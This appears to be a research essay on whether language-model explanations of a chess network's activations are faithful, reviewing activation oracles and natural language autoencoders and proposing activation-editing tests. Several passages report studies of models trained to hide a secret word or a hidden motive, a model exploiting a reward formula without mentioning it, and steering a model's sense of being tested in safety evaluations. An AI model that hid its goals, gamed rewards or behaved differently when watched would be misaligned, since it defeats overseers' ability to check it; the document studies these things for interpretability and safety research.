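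Another experiment reversed the situation, so that only the verbalizer had learned a set of fantasy facts. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, because the target's activations couldn't contain the answers. LIT scored between 12 and 45 percent, depending on the question, and Patchscopes between 24 and 50 percent. Lucky guesses probably account for part of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but even those guesses came from what the verbalizer had learned.

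In chess, this failure would be an explanation that credits Leela with a plan that came only from the language model. If the plan is good, checking it with Stockfish or a strong player would not reveal the false attribution.

### How defenders reply

Defenders of these methods accept much of the criticism, but think it applies only to particular verbalizers and tests. One reply is that a verbalizer can't report facts that the activations barely contain. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to read fantasy facts from the activations, and it was right only 18 to 38 percent of the time on people who weren't in its training data. A verbalizer may fail at such a task because the activations contain too little information, rather than because it substitutes its own knowledge for what they contain.

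Another reply is that broader training helps. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained verbalizers on about a million varied examples and rebuilt the test with shuffled facts, because the original data weren't public. With open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent for an untrained verbalizer to 14 percent for a trained one, and with Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35 percent. The input contained only the person's name, so at least some of the correct answers probably came from the activations.

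Karvonen and colleagues got their best evidence from models that other researchers had trained to hint at a word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from such a model, and the word didn't appear in the text. It named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues also admit that their oracles are often wrong and give an answer even when they have little evidence for it.

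*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a control in which the same text went through three copies of a model, each with a different secret word. The verbalizer gave three different answers. Text inversion can't explain the difference, because the text was identical.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) acknowledges that oracles are often vague, that they invent details and that text inversion makes them hard to evaluate. Activations did seem to help with one task, explaining why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. An oracle given the activations for the last 50 tokens scored only 2.10 out of 5, but it beat a language model given the full text and no activations. In many settings, the paper says, one can learn as much by reading what the model wrote.

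They expect oracles to be most useful where a model does a lot of computation in a single pass and leaves no written trace. Leela's network, playing without search, fits that description. But the persuasive tests on language models rely on facts missing from the input, and chess has no obvious equivalent. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a reader of activations can outperform a reader of the transcript only on facts trained into the model. Everything true about a chess position follows from the board, so a strong enough player could work it out without Leela.

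You can't tell from the board how a particular network went wrong. In the puzzle where T82 retreats its queen instead of forcing mate in two, a writer who saw the board and the move could say that the retreat is safe, or that it misses a mate. The writer couldn't know that the mating capture was the network's top choice until the last layers. Explanations that reliably reported such facts would be strong evidence of access to the network, and researchers should look for that evidence in positions like this one.

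### Five inputs for the same language model

The same reasoning suggests a test for a system like CCC. The same language model would comment on the same moves by Leela's network, with five different inputs:

- **Board only.** The model has to guess the move as well as the reasons for it.
- **Board, move and evaluation.** The model learns what Leela chose and how good Leela considers the position.
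- **Leela's concept scores.** Probes read these from the activations, and the model receives them along with the board, move and evaluation.
- **Stockfish 8's concept scores.** These replace Leela's scores and come straight from the old hand-written formula.
- **Shuffled concept scores.** These are Leela's scores for a different position.

The rest of the prompt, including any list of attacks and worked examples, would have to stay the same. Players would then rate how correct the comments are, without knowing which input produced them. The results could follow several patterns:

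| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The board alone does as well as anything else | The language model finds the move and good reasons for it by itself |
| The move and evaluation help, but no concept scores add to that | The board and the engine's verdict are enough |
| All three sets of scores help equally | Mentioning concepts helps, but the values don't matter |
| Leela's and Stockfish 8's scores help equally, and more than shuffled ones | Accurate concepts help, but the network isn't needed to supply them |
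| Stockfish 8's scores help more than Leela's | The probes lose information or add errors |
| Leela's scores help more than Stockfish 8's | The activations supply something useful that the formula lacks |

The fourth result seems the most likely, and it is the one to expect if the substitution objection is right. Kim and colleagues themselves write that functions computing the concepts directly are "relatively more accurate" than extracted concepts.

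Parfenova's results with irrelevant explanations show why comparisons with shuffled scores need careful interpretation. Suppose comments are rated 0.50 for correctness without concept scores, 0.52 with Leela's and 0.35 with shuffled ones. Of the 0.17 gap between Leela's scores and shuffled ones, 0.15 comes from the harm that false hints do, and only 0.02 comes from Leela's scores improving the comments. A strong language model might also ignore a shuffled score that doesn't fit the board, so it would be better to shuffle between positions with similar material.

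Researchers should also pick positions where Leela's and Stockfish 8's scores are likely to put different concepts at the top, such as the half-finished queen exchanges that McGrath and colleagues found. If the top concepts were the same in 80 percent of positions, a test on 50 random moves would include only about ten where a difference in concepts could explain a difference in the comments.

Correctness ratings alone would miss some of what the activations can add, because a comment is marked down for repeating one of Leela's misjudgments. A second test could measure how well the comments help readers predict Leela's move or evaluation in a slightly altered position. If comments based on Leela's scores led to better predictions than comments based on Stockfish 8's, they would contain information about Leela itself. They still might not explain why Leela chose its move, since a network can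 represent a concept without using it.

### Which comparisons researchers have made

Kim and colleagues tested parts of this list. Their plain GPT-4o received the board and the move, so they had no version with the board alone. The players' ratings of relevance and completeness rose, as well as correctness. Relevance rose from 0.49 for plain GPT-4o to 0.56 with an engine's evaluation and 0.67 with CCC's full prompt, and completeness rose from 0.40 to 0.49 to 0.59. The players agreed much less on these two measures than on correctness. No version used Stockfish 8's own scores or shuffled scores, so the results can't distinguish between the last four rows of the table.

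In their mate-in-one test, GPT-4o scored 98.2 percent when the prompt included engine output containing the winning move. It scored 73.6 percent when the prompt stated only that a mate existed, and 56.4 percent without help. The gain from 56.4 to 73.6 percent is the better guide to what a concept can contribute, because that prompt didn't give away the move.

S I and colleagues made similar comparisons using activations instead of concept scores. For commentary, a language model they trained without any engine scored 0.13, LLAMIA's text-only twin scored 0.40, and LLAMIA scored 0.75. LLAMIA's score also dropped when they swapped some of its tokens between positions. Together, these results are better evidence that LLAMIA uses position-specific information from Leela than anything available for CCC. But accurate information about the board would produce the same pattern, and they had no version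 with Stockfish 8's scores to show how much of the gap ordinary chess concepts would close.

The missing comparisons for CCC would take little extra work. Kim and colleagues have published their code, and they already used Stockfish 8 to label the positions for their probes. Their five players each rated 250 comments in about four hours. Adding comments based on Stockfish 8's scores and on shuffled scores for the same 50 moves would give each player another 100 comments to rate, which would take roughly an hour and a half.

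## Does changing the network's activations change the explanation to match?

The five-input test varies the information the language model receives about Leela but leaves Leela unchanged. In a more demanding test, a researcher edits Leela's activations partway through its forward pass, lets the remaining layers compute a move, and has the language model write a new explanation from the edited activations. If the explanation describes what drives the choice of move, it should change when the move changes.

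Jenner et al. and Sandmann et al. changed Leela's activations and observed the effect on its moves. Neither study included explanations, so neither tested whether an explanation would change to match.

### Removing a concept from the activations

The toy networks with two activations already showed the simplest edit, which removes a concept vector. For a vector w of any length and a list of activations a, the formula is

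a′ = a − (w · a / w · w) w

The fraction is how much of w must be subtracted to bring the concept score to zero. In the earlier example with invented numbers for the queen move to d3, the vector for danger to Black's king is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and the activations before the move are (2, 1, 0), so the danger score is 0.5. Since w · w is 0.75, the formula subtracts 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, of the vector. That leaves activations of (1.67, 1.33, −0.33), which have a danger score of zero.

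Suppose the later layers score the queen move by a₁ − a₂ + a₃, and a quiet pawn move by half of a₂ + a₃. The edit lowers the queen move's score from 1 to 0 and leaves the pawn move's score at 0.5. If these are the only two candidates, the queen move's probability falls from 62 to 38 percent and the network switches to the pawn move. A network whose later layers ignored this direction, like the second toy network, would still play the queen move.

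In a real network, a score of zero may not mean "no danger", so it may be better to set the score to its average over ordinary positions. The researcher should also make an equally large change in a random direction, to check whether any change of that size would alter the move.

### Four possible results

| | The text changes to match | The text stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The move changes** | The text may report a cause of the move | The text leaves out a cause, or took its reason from the board |
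| **The move stays the same** | The text reports something the network registers but doesn't need for this move | Neither depends on the concept, or the edit was too weak |

Once the danger to Black's king is gone from the activations, the explanation should stop giving that danger as a reason. A reworded sentence about the same danger doesn't count as a match.

If editing the activations changes both the move and the explanation, the explanation may have changed only because the move did. A language model that is given a new move will give new reasons for it, whatever the activations contain. To check for this, the researcher can give the language model the edited activations with the original move, and the original activations with the new move. If the reasons depend only on the move, the explanation is plausible narration that isn't grounded in the activations.

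If removing a concept's features doesn't change the network's move, that is fairly weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept, because later layers may make up for the loss. BT4 seemed to do this when Lin and colleagues removed its bishop features.

### What the test would show for each chess system

CCC would pass half of this test almost automatically. Its prompt lists the concepts in order of how much the move changes their scores. If someone removes the king-danger vector from the activations both before and after the queen move, the change in that score has to be zero:

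| Concept | Change in score, original activations | Change in score, king danger removed |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to Black's king | +2.0 | 0 |
| White's space | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| White's mobility | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| White's material | 0 | 0 |

Mobility is now at the top of the list, so GPT-4o would probably write about mobility. But mobility rose only because its vector overlaps with the one for king danger. The new comment would follow from that arithmetic and wouldn't show how Leela chooses moves. It would also be a bad comment, because the queen move still reduces White's mobility on the board.

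For CCC, the informative part of the test is therefore whether Leela's move also changes, which can be checked without a language model. If Leela would no longer play the queen to d3, that would give some support to the claim that it chose the move because of the danger to Black's king.

The text from LLAMIA and QUEEN might or might not follow a change in the chess network's activations, so both halves of the test are informative. S I and colleagues swapped some of LLAMIA's tokens, but they retrained the system each time. Their results therefore show how useful the tokens are, but not whether a trained system's text follows a change in Leela's activations. LLAMIA also normally receives Leela's preferred moves as text, which would reveal the new move. A version trained on the tokens alone would suit this test better, and it scored 0.73 for commentary, against 0.75 for the full system.

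QUEEN poses a different problem because it reads Leela's early layers as well as its late ones. An edit in layer 8 leaves the first seven layers unchanged, and the language model might infer the danger to the king from those. If the text stayed the same, one couldn't tell whether QUEEN had ignored the edit or inferred the danger from the earlier layers. The edit might also make QUEEN misidentify where the pieces are, since it gets their locations from the same activations. Its training questions can be used to check for this. After the edit, QUEEN should still correctly answer which pieces are on the g-file.

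### Turning activations into words and back

Research on language models has gone further in linking activations to text. The most developed method is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic researchers presented in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). They set out to describe activations without any correct descriptions to learn from, and they test a description by trying to rebuild the activations from it.

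An NLA has two parts that both start as copies of the language model under study, the target. The verbalizer receives the target's activations for one token, in place of a word's embedding in its prompt, and writes four or five short passages about them. The reconstructor reads those passages and produces a list of numbers that should match the original activations. It uses only the target's layers up to the one the activations came from, plus a final linear step.

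Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to write descriptions from which the reconstructor can closely recover the original activations. The reconstructor learns at the same time, using ordinary regression to predict the activations from the descriptions. The researchers report the share of variance recovered. This is the r² that McGrath and colleagues used for their probes, applied to whole lists of activations instead of a single concept.

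This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and both parts of the NLA train on these summaries. Training then penalizes the verbalizer's output for departing far from that style. The NLAs recovered 30 to 40 percent of the variance after the warm start and 60 to 80 percent at the end of training.

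The researchers also checked whether the verbalizer's wording contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French only slightly reduced the share recovered, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

### Editing the words to change the behaviour

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit a description and see what the target does with the result. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description was already full of rabbits, which suggests that the model had planned its rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference, Δ, to the model's activations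 h at the line break:

h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and α sets the size of the edit. When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

A vector made from text about mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference between the two descriptions' vectors to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's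 behaviour, and the experiment appears not to work through Anthropic's public interface.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about the situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading, in which the model may respond as it would to a prompt that said even numbers are penalised, because the vector carries the content of the edit. The result shows that the edited state affects the choice, but the state might represent the instructions or be a leaning towards a certain output.

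Another limit is that the vector comes entirely from the reconstructor, so a researcher could get one from a made-up description. If a similar tool for Leela turned "the rook will mate on h4" into activations, and Leela then played for the mate, that would show that the tool can put the idea into Leela's activations, but not that the idea was already there.

Another of their experiments is closer to the paired test because it edits the activations before examining the descriptions. The researchers pushed Opus 4.6's activations towards or away from the idea that it was being tested. In all six sets of tasks they tried, the NLA's descriptions mentioned testing more often after a push towards the idea and less often after a push away from it. In three safety tests, pushing away from the idea also made the model express suspicion less often in its own writing. The descriptions and the behaviour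 changed together, as they should if the descriptions are faithful. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would respond to the same push in the same way, so the experiment doesn't test whether the descriptions' exact wording is right.

### Good reconstructions from false sentences

Many of the NLA's sentences are false. In the couplet experiment, the description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which wasn't in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions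 improved.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this is a flaw in the test. A good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify the activations, but the text can still describe them wrongly. Similarly, "the house with the haunted attic" can direct a visitor to the right house even if there are no ghosts. If the reconstructor has learned that mentions of one Korean chronicle tend to accompany activations about Korean history in general, naming that chronicle helps it even when the chronicle is the wrong one.

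Deleting claims one at a time gives the critics partial support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the reconstruction suffered more when they deleted true claims than when they deleted false ones. But false claims that were related to the topic also helped, and the pattern was too noisy to judge any single sentence by. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a similar test, which reverses a claim and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. It measures reconstruction by

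r = (cos − floor) / (1 − floor)

where cos is the similarity between the original and rebuilt activations, and floor is the similarity expected by chance. Suppose the floor is 0.2, and changing "Black's king is in danger" to "Black's king is safe" lowers the similarity from 0.8 to 0.6. Then r falls from 0.75 to 0.50, so the reconstruction depends on the claim. The paper treats whether a claim is true as a separate matter, because a reconstruction can depend on wording whose content is false.

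The descriptions can still be useful despite Šekrst and Geld's objection. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated investigator had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data that had implanted the motive, the investigator succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming anything important by another method. That is reasonable for an investigator looking for leads, but a chess comment usually consists of a few specific claims, the kind an NLA gets wrong most often.

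### Better descriptions and the question "why"

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce the number of false claims in an NLA for the small model Qwen3-8B. Briefly, at the end of training, they used another language model to reward verifiably true claims about the input text and penalise false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other measures. Applying the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vague instead.

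They also found that descriptions can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. On one test, Qwen had to answer a maths problem immediately, and a judge checked whether the description named a plausible method. Scores rose early in training, then fell while the reconstructions were still improving. Details that help an investigator may do little to improve reconstruction.

Their most relevant test for chess is about why a model gave an answer. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then had to use the NLA's description to decide whether the mark was the cause. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes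 to the method clearly helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They cite an earlier finding that several activation-reading methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

"Leela played the knight move because of the mate on h4" is the same kind of claim, since it implies that Leela would have played something else without the mate. If activations contain little information about such alternatives, we would need interventions even with a perfect description of the activations.

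Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely. It now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic's monitoring already includes tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

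### Could the method work on a chess network?

All the NLAs above describe language models, which makes the task much easier. A copy of the target can already write English, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it has some ability to describe its own activations before any training. A copy of Leela's network can't write or read a description.

The connections in LLAMIA and QUEEN could replace the verbalizer, since both already let a language model read Leela's activations. A second language model could serve as the reconstructor by reading the comment and learning to output Leela's activations. For a single layer of BT4, it would have to output 65,536 activations per position, whereas the verbalizer in an ordinary NLA can write up to about 500 tokens to describe the few thousand activations of one token. Describing one square at a time, such as h4 in the knight sacrifice position, would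 be more practical.

The choice of layer would also matter. In the hidden-motive test, explanations from an NLA at a layer just before the model's midpoint included the motive, while those from NLAs at a later layer included only some of the habits it caused. Bazzani and Mossing dealt with a similar problem by giving the verbalizer 28 layers at once. In the knight sacrifice position, what T82 computes about h4 has largely moved to g6 by the last layers, so a tool that read only h4 in a late layer could miss the mate.

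The warm start needs texts too, and the obvious choices are human comments or statements based on Stockfish 8's concepts. These texts could have a lasting influence. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* discusses an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who varied only the warm-start texts for one model. The paper concludes that training for reconstruction doesn't remove false explanations. If the first texts gave an exposed king as the reason for every sacrifice, the finished verbalizer might keep doing so.

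A trained reconstructor also couldn't simply grade comments from CCC or QUEEN, because a low score may only mean that the text isn't in the style the reconstructor learned. In an informal test on a language model, Lin and Chanin (2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*) gave an NLA's reconstructor labels that another method had written for the model's features, and the scores were almost always very bad.

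### A chess position is too easy to describe

The most serious obstacle is that a verbalizer for Leela could get an excellent score without explaining anything. Leela's activations are determined entirely by its input, which is the current position and the few before it. If the verbalizer simply listed the pieces and their squares, which takes one line, a reconstructor that had learned to imitate Leela could calculate the activations almost perfectly.

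Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise the same danger for language models, and their NLAs do sometimes quote the input. But they train on activations from texts longer than the description limit, so the verbalizer can't copy everything. A similar limit wouldn't work in chess unless it allowed only a handful of words. Banning lists of pieces would help a little, but a detailed comment about threats and weak squares also reveals much of the position.

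If we gave the reconstructor the board from the start and scored only what the text adds, a good enough reconstructor would need no text. The text could improve the score only by making up for weaknesses in the reconstructor, which is a strange thing to reward an explanation for.

Editing Leela's activations would solve this problem. If a researcher removes the king-danger vector halfway through the network, or copies in activations from another position, the board no longer determines the later activations. Suppose a reconstructor given only the board recovers 60 percent of the variance in the edited activations, and one also given the description recovers 75 percent. The extra 15 points must come from something the verbalizer got from the activations, because the edit can't be inferred from the board or general chess knowledge. The same edits could be used for the paired test by a researcher,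 who can also see whether Leela changes its move.

The edits would need to be varied. If they came only from a list of named concepts, the verbalizer could learn to recognise those concepts, and training would not teach it to describe anything else. Tests should therefore include kinds of edit that were absent from training. Even a verbalizer that reliably reports edits might write ordinary commentary when Leela's activations are unedited, because it could again work everything out from the board.
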